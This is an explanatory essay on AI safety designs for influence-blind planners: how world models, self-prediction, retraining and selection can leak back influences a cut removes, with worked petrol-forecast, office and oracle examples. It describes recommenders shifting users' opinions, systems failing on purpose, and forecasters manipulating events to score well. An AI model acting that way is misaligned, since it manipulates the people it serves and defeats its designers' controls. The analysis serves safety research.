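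The test also needs to be given a list of variables. If the list leaves out a decision, the test may mislabel that decision's effects as decisions. A designer can't save effort by testing the simulated caretaker inside the world model, because a network that has learned her as a fixed mechanism will predict that she keeps flipping the rewired switch as before. The test will then class her with the thermostat, which is the error it was meant to catch.

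Kenton and colleagues also found that a graph that looks correct can omit an influence. *Agent Incentives* had proposed a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and its graph showed no incentive to change those opinions. But designers would commonly train such a model on how past users reacted to content. If people's opinions responded to content differently, the click model and the recommendations would change too. By the adaptation test, the recommender is therefore influencing its users in a goal-directed way. Similarly, a planner's click predictor could reintroduce an influence that a cut had removed.

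### Whether networks keep agents apart

Tagging would be easier if networks already stored information about each agent in a separate place. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) studied a language model reading stories where two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other knowing. The model links each character to an object and its state through internal markers that record their order, held in a small part of its activity. When a question asks what a character believes, the model uses these markers to look up the answer. If the story mentions that one character can see the other, a further marker adds information about what the observed character did. There may be no stored entry for the belief itself, so an editor would have to change the links used in the lookup.

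Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on records of simple simulated agents that react to one another. Each agent has a hidden state, and the best possible predictor keeps a running estimate of it. For five such agents, separate estimates take 40 dimensions, compared with 59,048 for a joint estimate. The networks kept the estimates separate, and a linear readout recovered those for a pair of agents almost perfectly.

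Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the network's estimate for one agent with an estimate from a different record and left the other agent's estimate unchanged. They calculated the exact prediction a perfect predictor would make from the new combination. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and this target, and partial edits produced predictions in between. However, such edits did not work well on some of the simulated processes.

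The separation also depended on seeing everything the agents did. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions in another simulation, the best predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because the two estimates could no longer be separated. Networks trained on such records also used more dimensions. Records of real people are more like these incomplete ones, since most human thinking is unobserved. Even when a network has separate parts, they don't prove that separate agents produced the record. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint record of two sequences could have come from two agents reacting to each other, and it is not known which of the possible divisions a network will tend to learn.

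Giving a model a separate part for representing other agents does not guarantee much control over its predictions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts where a walker is heading and has an explicit entry for each of 24 places, recording whether the walker believes it is open. Changing the entry for the walker's actual goal to "closed" reliably lowered the predicted chance of going there, but only by about 2 percentage points when the model had been given a quarter of the route, and by less at the halfway point. People seldom set out for a place they believe is closed, so the model was probably still basing its prediction mostly on the route.

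*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that choose their own moves on a grid. Editing a model's written reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred, while editing a hidden representation that predicted how decisive the model would be had much less effect. This result concerns the models' own choices, not predictions about others, but it shows that information can be readable in a network without controlling what the network does.

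### Whether an edit amounts to a cut

To reproduce a cut, an edit must hold the caretaker's decision fixed while preserving the action's other effects. After the edit, a false gas report should no longer lower the predicted heating bill, but it should still incur the 0.5 penalty. In small simulations, Ehrlich and colleagues made edits that come close to this, but they checked only the next prediction, and a planner looks several steps ahead. A transformer processes the earlier record again at each step, so it may infer from the report that the caretaker is on her way to the switch, and undo the edit. The planner would have to repeat the edit at every step, as it does with the recommender's mood.

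An edit can also put the network in a situation it has never had to represent. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of what an environment would do under any actions from a model of what happens when one particular agent acts in it. In their example, the environment holds a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, and the other leaves it unchanged and gives a noisy reading of it. A model that must handle any sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because each further reading can make the bit's value more certain. If the agent never takes more than two readings before a reset, a handful of states are enough. A network trained on that agent's record may predict the record perfectly but give no sensible prediction for a tenth consecutive reading.

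The office records could have the same effect. If every gas report led the caretaker to turn off the heating, a network could store the report and her response as a single feature, "gas emergency", without predicting any worse. No edit could then hold her response fixed without also changing the report. Even if the network stored them separately, the records would contain no case where she ignored a gas report, so its prediction for the edited case would be an extrapolation. The score might then still include some of the forbidden influence, or the predicted temperature might change for no reason.

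A simulator could show which of these happens. The experimenter would replace the simulated caretaker's decisions with random ones, vary the planner's actions independently, and compare the resulting bills with the edited network's predictions. If the predicted bill still fell after a gas report, the prediction would still include the report's influence on the caretaker. If the predictions were wrong for actions unrelated to the caretaker, the edit would be changing predictions it should leave alone. Passing this test would show only that the edit works for simulated caretakers, who have no thoughts beyond those the programmer gave them.

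## World models that predict the planner itself

The office building's records include the planner's actions as well as the caretaker's. Each time the planner opens the blinds, the records gain an example of what it does in a certain situation. A network that learns to predict the records can therefore learn how the planner chooses, even if the network's designers wanted it to learn only what the planner's actions cause.

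Holtman considers two forms this could take. In one, a designer trains a separate function M alongside the world model L, which predicts the next situation from a situation and an action. M predicts the action from the situation, so it approximates the planner's policy. Holtman calls this a type of self-knowledge. Some people worry that it might confuse an intelligent machine in dangerous ways, but he sets this aside for his agents because none of their planning worlds uses M.

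In the other form, the self-knowledge is inside L. The world model may include a copy of the computer that runs the planner, built from observations of the machine or from design documents on the internet. When the planner supplies an action, L could ignore it, compute what the copied computer would do, and predict the consequences of that instead.

Suppose the copy opens the blinds on sunny mornings. Opening them still costs 1 and saves 3 on heating, so the planner should score opening at 2 and leaving them shut at 0. But L predicts that the heating will go off whether or not the planner opens them, so opening scores 2 and leaving them shut scores 3. The planner leaves them shut, and the heating stays on. After retraining, the copy leaves the blinds shut, and L predicts that the heating will stay on whatever the planner does. Opening now scores −1 and leaving them shut scores 0. The blinds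 stay shut every day, and L predicts each day correctly.

To see why the record can't expose the mistake, let S(s′ | s, a) be the true probability of the next situation s′, and suppose the planner is deterministic, so that it always takes action π(s) in situation s. The correct model and the model that ignores its input are

L(s′ | s, a) = S(s′ | s, a),

L⁻(s′ | s, a) = S(s′ | s, π(s)).

In every recorded step a equals π(s), so the two models assign the same probability to what happened. Their predictions differ only for actions the planner did not take, and the planner needs those predictions to choose an action. Holtman's standard for reasonable learning compares L with the world on every combination of situation and action. L⁻ fails that standard but passes a weaker one that uses only the combinations in the record.

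A network can ignore its input without containing a copy of any computer. *AnyGoal* (2026) points out that where the recorded actions vary little in a given situation, a network can fit the data by learning

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a),

where T gives the effects of each action. This is a forecast of what usually happens next under the old policy, and the supplied action makes no difference to it.

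### Fifty steps in ten thousand

Holtman expects random exploration and a preference for compact models to rule out L⁻ in most cases, provided the record is large enough. How much these two are needed depends on how often the planner departs from its usual choice.

Suppose the planner chooses between two actions 10,000 times, and picks uniformly at random 1% of the time. It makes about 100 random choices, half of which match what it would have done anyway. The correct model and L⁻, which ignores its input, therefore differ on only about 50 steps. Even if L⁻ gets all 50 wrong, it is right 99.5% of the time, and a tester who looks at average accuracy could easily miss the difference.

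A preference for compactness can be measured against those 50 steps. Count the bits needed to write down each model, then add the bits needed to record what happened, given that model's predictions. If every action has one certain outcome, the correct model needs no bits for the outcomes. The other model does best by giving the usual outcome a probability of 99.5%, at a cost of

50 log₂(1/0.005) + 9,950 log₂(1/0.995) ≈ 454 bits,

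or about 57 characters of plain text. The correct model therefore wins only if its own description is less than 454 bits longer. With a million steps the allowance rises to about 45,400 bits, which supports Holtman's condition that the record be large.

It is less clear that the correct model is usually the compact one. L⁻ has to predict the planner's choice somehow, and copying a planner that makes 200,000 predictions per decision would take a lot of computation. But a well-controlled system may be easier to predict than its parts. If the planner keeps the office at 20 degrees, the rule "it will be 20 degrees" fits the record almost perfectly without describing the blinds, heating or weather, all of which the correct model has to describe. This short rule becomes more attractive as the planner gets better at controlling the temperature.

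The 50 steps may also be spread across many types of situation. If the office has 1,000 equally common types, about 950 of them will contain no departure, and the network has to generalise from the rest. Two departures in a row are even rarer, occurring about once in 40,000 steps, yet a planner that scores sequences needs predictions about them all the time.

To protect the agent's computer, Holtman proposes surrounding it with sensors and switching off random exploration whenever they detect an intrusion. This is a sensible precaution, but during an intrusion the record would then contain only the planner's own choices. The model would have little evidence about actions close to the agent's hardware, where a mistake could disable the safety mechanisms.

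The random choices also have to be unpredictable to the network. Programs usually generate random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, so a perfect copy of the computer would reproduce them, and L⁻ would fit all 10,000 steps again. Real networks are unlikely to reproduce the numbers, and a physical source of noise would prevent it.

### Evidence from trained networks

Networks sometimes learn to ignore actions. *ActSWM* (2026) compares world models' predictions for open-world games under the recorded actions with their predictions from the same starting point when every action is set to zero. Giving the models a longer history and training them over several steps improved their predictions under the recorded actions. But the two sets of predictions remained nearly indistinguishable, so the improvement did not come from better use of the actions.

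*Does the Action Matter?* (2026) compares the problem to a known fault in driving systems trained by imitation, which tend to continue the car's past motion instead of responding to the scene. A world model for driving can similarly extend the motion it has just observed without relying on the action.

Other networks' predictions do change with the actions they are given. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) replaced recorded robot actions with actions from another attempt at the same task. Across 36,843 pairs, the true actions gave the closer prediction 89.3–95.2% of the time, depending on how far ahead the network was predicting. *Magic-W0* (2026) replaced a robot's actions while keeping its camera images, instructions and body position fixed, and found that the network's predictions of shape, motion and future content changed.

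These results support Holtman's "usually" for some systems but not for others. They can't show whether any of the networks had learned a model of its planner, because a network that simply continues the recent past shows the same insensitivity.

A network that ignores the action completely can't restore an influence the planner has removed, because it makes the same prediction for every action. The planner then chooses using the other terms in its formula, such as the penalty for opening the blinds. The influence can return when the network uses the first action but predicts the later ones itself.

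### When the network fills in the later actions

A planner that looks far ahead can save a lot of computation by setting only its first action and using the network to predict the total result. With ten possible actions and 20 steps, it scores ten candidates instead of 10^20 sequences. But the predicted result then depends on what the network predicts the system will do in the other 19 steps.

The factory costs 1 to build today and earns 5 if the system runs it tomorrow. If LCDT's fixed probability of running it is 0.1, building scores −1 + 5 × 0.1 = −0.5, and the planner does not build. Suppose the planner instead uses the network's prediction of total earnings over both days. If the system in the record ran 95% of the factories it built, the network predicts −1 + 5 × 0.95 = 3.75 for building, and the planner builds.

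In symbols, let a₂ be tomorrow's action and Q the fixed distribution over it. The planner should have computed

Σ_{a₂} Q(a₂) E[R | s, do(a), do(a₂)],

but the network returned

Σ_{a₂} P(a₂ | s, do(a)) E[R | s, do(a), a₂].

A single predicted number again includes the effect of today's action on tomorrow's choice, although no line of the planner's code adds it.

Deliberate failure can return in the same way. If the record contains a system that failed on purpose in the iterated imitation game, the network will predict that more wrong answers, and then the large final reward, will follow a first wrong answer. A planner that chooses only the first answer will therefore get it wrong on purpose.

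The network may also predict the behaviour of a different planner. If its training records come from an earlier version that ran its factories, and the new version will leave them idle, the network will still predict earnings from each new factory that it will never produce. Retraining on the new version's behaviour would help, although it raises other problems because the predictions affect the behaviour they describe.

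Holtman's agents and the robot planners avoid this because the planner sets every later action itself, at the cost of a larger search.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

If self-prediction causes these problems, a designer might keep the system out of its own world model. Steven Byrnes proposed this in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), a forum post he described as preliminary brainstorming. His oracle, a system that only answers questions, would learn by filling in missing parts of a large body of data, such as the internet. Its world model would give no special status to the machine it ran on. For example, it might learn from news stories that a supercomputer in Mexico was running an AI project without identifying that project as itself.

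To find a cure for cancer, people would ask the oracle for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years, and then test the treatment described in that scenario. Byrnes argued that the oracle would not manipulate anyone or try to preserve itself, because its model would not represent it as a physical thing whose outputs have effects.

Byrnes saw that the oracle could still predict itself from the outside. Once the cancer cure was in the newspapers, the oracle's data would include stories about the oracle, and perhaps its source code. If asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might describe scientists in Mexico consulting their oracle, and then have to predict that oracle's answer. It could not simulate itself exactly, because the simulation would need to contain another simulation, and so on without end. If its rough model of itself wrongly represented it as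 manipulative, its answer might be manipulative too. Byrnes thought such a specific error extremely unlikely, but suggested asking only about discoverers who had no access to an AI oracle.

A network can therefore predict a fixed planner from a public description of the machine, without having a concept of "me". Holtman gives the example of design documents on the internet.

One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but said nobody knew how to build one or tell in advance whether a system would be one. A predictor is often more accurate if it represents the fact that it affects the world, so training for accuracy may produce a self-model. Byrnes had offered Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that searches for the simplest program that explains its data, as an example of a self-unaware system. He later corrected this, because the program the method finds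 might still have a self-model.

Another commenter thought that removing every feedback loop carrying information about the system would be enough, but doubted that anyone could do it. The commenter had worked at an advertising company that removed personal details from its data to the legal standard, and later found that it could still narrow each customer down to three people on average. Byrnes replied that he wanted to block a different link, the one that would bring information about the model's own internal operations, such as what it had just written to a register, into the model. The model could still include the effects of AI projects on the world. The commenter answered that the boundary between a program and the world exists only in our models, because the program runs on hardware that is part of the world.

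Adding a planner makes the proposal even harder to carry out. Byrnes counted ordinary reinforcement learning agents as self-aware because an agent's model represents "its own actions", and a planner's world model must take those actions as input. He wrote in a footnote that an agent built on a self-unaware system would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting to that model, with hard-to-predict results. His next post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, replaced the proposal, and in a later note on that post he says he is no longer excited about the direction.

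### Agents that include themselves in their predictions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes self-prediction part of the design. Its idealised agents weigh hypotheses about a *universe*, meaning the agent together with its surroundings. Each hypothesis predicts both the agent's actions and its observations. When the agent acts, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action. It therefore treats its own action as evidence, like the sequence model that predicted a prize in whichever box it opened. Meulemans and colleagues chose this evidential version partly because current prediction models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

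A planner that relies on such predictions can reject its best action. In a made-up example, one hypothesis has a weight of 99%. Under this hypothesis, the planner takes action B only once in 10,000 steps, and the reward is 1 for action A and 2 for action B. Under the other hypothesis, which has a weight of 1%, everything happens at random and the average reward is 0.5 for either action.

| | Score for A | Score for B |
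|---|---|---|
| Action set from outside, do(a) | 0.995 | 1.985 |
| Action treated as evidence | 1.00 | 0.53 |

When the planner supplies B, the likely hypothesis loses nearly all its weight, because under it B almost never happens. The prediction for B then comes mostly from the random universe. The planner takes A, as the likely hypothesis predicted, and gains no experience of B.

Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give every action nonzero probability, because the prediction for an action with zero probability would be undefined. They note that including one completely random universe among the agent's hypotheses is enough, and the example above meets this requirement. They also prove that the agent's predictions become accurate over time along the course of events it actually follows, if its hypotheses give enough weight to the truth. The proof does not cover predictions about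 actions the agent never takes.

One reason to favour evidential reasoning is that it lets similar agents cooperate. Suppose a planner and an exact copy of it must each decide, without communicating, whether to pay 1 so that the other gets 3. If the planner assumes a 50% chance that its copy pays, whatever it chooses itself, paying scores 0.5 and refusing scores 1.5, so it refuses. But if the network treats the planner's choice as evidence that the copy will choose the same, paying scores 2 and refusing scores 0, so the planner pays.

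A network that predicts a copy of the planner could undermine influence-blind choice. The planner's decision and the copy's decision don't cause each other, so the causal graph has no arrow between them for LCDT to cut. The network's prediction still links them because both decisions come from the same code. To remove the link, the planner would have to treat the copy's decision as a separate variable and give it a fixed distribution. That would also remove the cooperation Meulemans and colleagues want.

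They also describe a planner that chooses only its next action and uses its self-model to predict all the later ones, which comes close to replacing planning with self-prediction. As the self-model learns to predict the improved choices, each new choice builds on them, so the planner effectively looks further and further ahead. Under additional assumptions, it ends up acting like a planner with no limit on how far ahead it plans. A short search in the code therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Holtman's N-step agent is different because its planning world ends after N steps, with no prediction of what comes later.

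### Repairs and tests

The simplest way to fix long predictions is to query the network one step at a time and have the planner supply every action, either from its own search or from a fixed distribution. This brings back the computation that the search requires, and it works only if the network responds correctly to the actions it receives.

More exploration helps. Raising the random share from 1% to 10% gives about 500 informative steps in 10,000 instead of 50, but the planner also departs from its best choice ten times as often. Occasionally taking several random actions in a row would provide evidence about sequences. In robotics, simulators can supply the missing cases more easily. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) varied the position, angle and timing of a robot's grasp in simulation, and so included failed grasps in its training data.

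The training target may also need to change. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes a common method in which a network learns to match an encoding of what happened next. That encoding already contains the effect of the action, and the network can learn to match it without using the action input. *UWM-JEPA* suggests also training on targets for alternative actions, which again requires knowing what those actions would have done.

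Before training the world model, designers can measure how well the history alone predicts the recorded actions. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) does this with small networks trained for the purpose. If history predicts 99.5% of the actions in a record with two possible actions, only about 0.5% of the steps can show whether the world model uses its action input.

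After training, a tester can change the actions supplied to the network and see whether its predictions change. If they do, the network is using the actions, but not necessarily correctly. The record contains the true outcome of only the action taken, so the tester needs a simulator or a real trial to check the prediction for a different action.

A test for a modelled planner has to change the planner while keeping the supplied action the same. In the office, version 1 might open the blinds on sunny mornings and version 2 might leave them shut. The tester gives the network the same morning and the action "open" twice, once with the design documents for version 1 and once with those for version 2. The predictions for the next hour should match. If the network predicts that the heating will go off when given the first set of documents but not the second, it is taking the action from its model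 of the planner.

A tester would learn nothing from editing the planner's code without changing the network's inputs, because the network's output would stay the same. If the network learned the planner's habits from old records instead of documents, the tester has to train a second network on records from version 2 of the planner and compare the two networks. Both sets of records need enough random actions, or the networks may differ only because they were trained on different actions.

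Some differences are legitimate. If the caretaker has also read about version 2, she may behave differently, and a good model should predict that. The tester can avoid this confusion by using predictions that cover too little time for people to react, or by specifying that nobody in the building has seen the documents. Long predictions should also change with the planner's code if the network fills in the later actions, but not if the planner supplies all of them.

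## Training data shaped by the system's own actions

A network can pass all of these tests and still give the planner predictions that reflect the planner's own influence. The tests check whether the network contains a model of the planner, but the influence may be in the events the network learned from. Once a system is in use, people react to its outputs, and the next version of the network is trained on records of those reactions. If that network is accurate, it will predict a world that the planner has already changed.

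### A forecast that changes the event

Suppose a network forecasts the chance that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Every Thursday a fixed planner publishes the forecast and decides whether to put on extra buses, which cost 0.5 and are worth 1 if the petrol runs out. Drivers who read a gloomy forecast fill their tanks early. If the published forecast is p, the chance of a shortage is

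q(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

The designers want the planner to ignore its influence on drivers, so they cut the arrow from the forecast to the shortage. The planner then takes a single shortage probability from the latest network and uses it whatever forecast it publishes.

Before anyone publishes forecasts, the stations run dry on 20% of weekends, so the first network forecasts 0.2. Publishing that forecast raises the chance of running dry to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34. A network retrained on the new records forecasts 0.34, which raises the chance to 0.438, and the next forecast raises it to 0.507. The forecasts converge to the *fixed point*, where the forecast equals the chance it produces, at p = 0.2 / (1 − 0.7), or about 0.667. Each retraining closes 30% of the remaining gap, so the forecast comes within 0.01 of the fixed point after eleven retrainings.

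At the first forecast, the buses score 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the planner leaves them in the depot. After the third retraining, they score just above zero, so the planner runs them. This is a leak, because the drivers' reactions to the forecasts have changed the planner's choice even though its code still applies the cut.

This can happen without any part of the system having a goal. Each network summarises its records accurately, and as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes, even an AI without situational awareness can produce a self-fulfilling prophecy. The outcome is also hard to call a plain mistake, because the town does need the buses when the chance of a shortage is two in three. But the designers wanted a choice that would suit a town where the forecasts had no effect, and the system no longer makes that choice.

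### Stable forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ its loss on an example z. Retraining repeatedly picks

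θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model, which means that it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would. In the petrol example, the stable forecast is 0.667.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. With squared error on a single probability, γ and β are both 2. The condition is therefore 0.7 < 1, and the petrol forecast converges.

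If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the event is certain after a forecast below one half and impossible after a forecast of one half or higher, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Traffic forecasts can have a milder form of this problem when drivers avoid a road where a jam is predicted.

There can also be several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. Working through the formula shows that retraining from a first forecast of 59% leads down to 10%, while a first forecast of 61% leads up to 90%. A small error in the first network could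 therefore determine whether the bank fails, even though every later network would be trained to be accurate.

Updating the network a little at a time doesn't prevent this drift. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that online learners converge to stability if their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, a condition that covers a very broad class of learners.

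### Selection for influence

So far the forecast has drifted without anything favouring one kind of influence over another. The result is different if something selects forecasts by how well they score after publication. For the petrol forecast, the expected squared error is

E(p) = (p − q(p))² + q(p)(1 − q(p)) = 0.2 + 0.3p − 0.4p².

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a shortage | Expected squared error |
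|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.244 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.100 |

The best score comes from forecasting that a shortage is certain, because this makes drivers' behaviour more predictable. The honest forecast of 0.667 scores worse than a forecast of 0. Perdomo and colleagues call the forecast with the lowest error after publication *performatively optimal*. They prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if people's reactions are weak enough, but in this example their bound guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.7. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where retraining converges to the model with the highest error of all.

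In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a system to predict as accurately as possible, and its staff begin to suspect that it could improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict. Demski uses the story to argue that a system judged only on accuracy can score well either by improving its forecasts or by influencing events to match them.

Whether training would exploit the second way depends on what it rewards. *Partial Agency*, a companion post, argues that ordinary supervised learning mostly would not. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by accepting a small loss on an earlier one. Training would penalise the earlier answer. The gain on the later question would strengthen whatever parts of the network helped answer it, including parts that had done nothing to make it easier. Training would therefore tend to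 favour parts that avoided the first loss. The post offers this as a rough intuition and notes an exception, since the same part of the network might both cause the change and exploit it. Reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit the second way because it explicitly credits earlier actions with later rewards.

Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of a second process that selects among such learners. In their supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the right prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. The learner can therefore increase its error now to remove an error later.

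Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost always predicted as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the surviving learners often gave up current accuracy to make later numbers easier to predict. The same happened in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Failures were more common when the outer loop intervened frequently.

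They found that the outer loop may measure performance over a longer period than the learner's own training does, so it can reward an investment that the training ignores. It can also pick up the correlation between successive actions that misled Q-learning in the same game. The Q-learning failures, however, depended on a special starting point that included an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. From that starting point, 10 of 30 learners in a larger set of runs mostly cooperated. Without it, Q-learning always learned to defect.

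Krueger and colleagues also applied population-based training to their simulated recommender. The outer loop compared 20 learners every 10 steps and kept the most accurate. With it, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted more quickly. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, and weaker learners caused less shift with the outer loop than without it. The simulation is crude and is built so that articles change users, so it shows that selection can increase influence, but not by how much on a real news site.

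Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes future numbers easier to predict, the next learner in that copy benefits. Swapping restored nearly the intended behaviour in both tests, though with 10 learners and an outer loop that acted at every step, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. It also stopped every Q-learning failure. In the recommender, it had no significant effect on the shift. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the copies diverge, so the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another.

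People can act as the outer loop. Suppose three towns each use a different version of the petrol network, with forecasts of 0.6, 0.667 and 0.75. Their expected errors are 0.236, 0.222 and 0.2, so an engineer who keeps the most accurate version will keep the third, which frightens drivers most. Repeating this selection over many generations would push the forecast towards 1. Bengio and colleagues' ban on selecting predictors by their results in deployment would prevent this, but not passive drift.

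A leak through selection is more serious than one through passive feedback. Passive feedback makes the planner's choice depend on an influence it should ignore, but nothing pushes the system to exert more of that influence. Selection does, so it brings back the pressure toward manipulation that influence-blind choice was supposed to remove.

### Learning only from unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to get the forecast that would be right if nobody saw it. Their *counterfactual oracle* answers questions, but on randomly chosen occasions the system hides the answer from everyone. They call this an *erasure event*. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If people do see the answer, the oracle gets no reward. With E for erasure, I_E equal to 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, F the quantity in question and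 o the answer, the reward is

R = I_E S(F, o).

If S rewards accurate answers, the best answer is E[F | E], the expected value of F when nobody reads the oracle's output. For the petrol stations this is 0.2, and retraining the oracle doesn't change it unless the underlying risk changes. If the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring, it also gains nothing by wording an answer to manipulate readers, because it earns no reward when anyone reads the answer.

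Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a prediction, the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course to make 10 would therefore make 13 if people saw a prediction of 10. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions stayed hidden, but not when they were public. The same discrepancy appears in the petrol example, where publishing 0.2 leads to an actual chance of 0.34. An influence-blind planner may need the 0.2, but a passenger deciding whether to take the bus would want the 0.34.

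The main drawback is the amount of data required, because only cases with erased forecasts can be used for training. At an erasure rate of 1%, it takes about 40,000 forecasts to collect the 400 unread ones needed to estimate a 20% chance to within roughly two percentage points. The event also has to happen without anyone seeing the forecast. To learn whether a medical treatment works, doctors must give the treatment after an erasure and record the result. They must not consult a second oracle instead, because the first oracle might then predict the effects of the second oracle's answer.

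Erasure also removes only the effect of the hidden answer. If drivers filled their tanks because of last week's forecast, or took a missing forecast as a bad sign, the data from unread weekends still reflect some of the system's influence.

Holtman describes a version in which erasures happen only in the planning world, so people always get their forecasts. The world model must then predict what would happen if nobody read them, and it has to extrapolate if its records contain only weekends when everybody did. Holtman also points out that people who ask about future risks usually want self-negating predictions, because a good warning leads them to prevent the harm.

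Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers believed to be safe. The oracle can learn from answers that people read, so it wastes no data, but it can still make its own answers come true. They advise against using this design for questions where naming an unlikely outcome would make that outcome likely.

### Frozen models and held-out people

Designers could instead stop retraining. A frozen petrol network would keep forecasting 0.2, and the actual chance would stay at 0.34. This requires no new data and prevents the drift, but the network can't learn about a new motorway or a closed refinery.

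Medical risk scores have the same problem. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of these women develop the condition. A score retrained on their records would underestimate the danger of the warning signs, and some women who needed aspirin might not get it.

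A score that no longer changes with retraining can still lead to inadequate treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, retraining may settle on a score of 30%. Doctors then give her a milder treatment than her untreated risk calls for, and the score is accurate only because this undertreatment leaves her actual risk at 30%.

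Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a *holdout set*, a randomly chosen group of patients who receive ordinary care without a score. The next version of the score is trained only on data from this group. Patients who were scored but not treated can't replace the holdout set, because the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them. People in the holdout set receive less well-targeted care, but the researchers argue that using one can still be the more ethical choice, because the alternatives make the score less accurate for everybody.

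A holdout group that is too small makes the new score inaccurate, while one that is too large leaves too many people without a useful score. Under assumptions that include a gradual change in risk over time, the total cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) for a population of N. A population a thousand times larger would then have about a hundred times the total cost, or a tenth as much per person.

Holding out individuals works when one person's score has little effect on anyone else. It would not work for the petrol forecast, because a driver who hasn't seen it still finds an empty station after other drivers have filled up. The planner would have to withhold forecasts from whole towns, and each town would count as roughly one observation per weekend. The same problem would arise with a recommender if its readers discussed the articles with people in the holdout group.

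### Working out the influence from successive forecasts

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows that in some cases nobody has to go without a forecast. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a *stable signal*, which does not depend on the model, and a fixed multiple of the deployed prediction. The petrol example has this form, with a stable signal of 0.2 and a multiplier of 0.7.

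Three successive forecasts are enough to calculate both the multiple and the uninfluenced value. The forecasts 0.2, 0.34 and 0.438 rise by 0.14 and then by 0.098. The multiple is 0.098 / 0.14 = 0.7, and the uninfluenced value is 0.34 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.2. The planner could use the uninfluenced value after its cut, while the town published whichever forecast it found most useful.

Hardt also studies a penalty on large predictions. If its strength is δ, retraining settles at

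p = 0.2 / (1 + δ − 0.7).

With δ = 0.7 the result is exactly 0.2, but choosing this δ requires knowing how strong the influence is. With a large enough penalty, retraining converges even when the prediction affects the outcome far more than the stable signal does.

These calculations use exact averages. If each retraining used data from only 100 weekends, the estimate of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.5, which is too large to be useful. With 10,000 weekends per round, the error would fall to about 0.05, but a single town would need nearly two centuries to collect that data. The method also fails if the strength of the reaction changes over time, as Hardt shows. After several false alarms, for example, drivers might well react less to the next one.

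### Scoring forecasts that affect events

A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting its true beliefs. Negative squared error is one example. The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, and the table of petrol forecasts shows what can happen when it does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even if exactly one fixed point exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5–10%.

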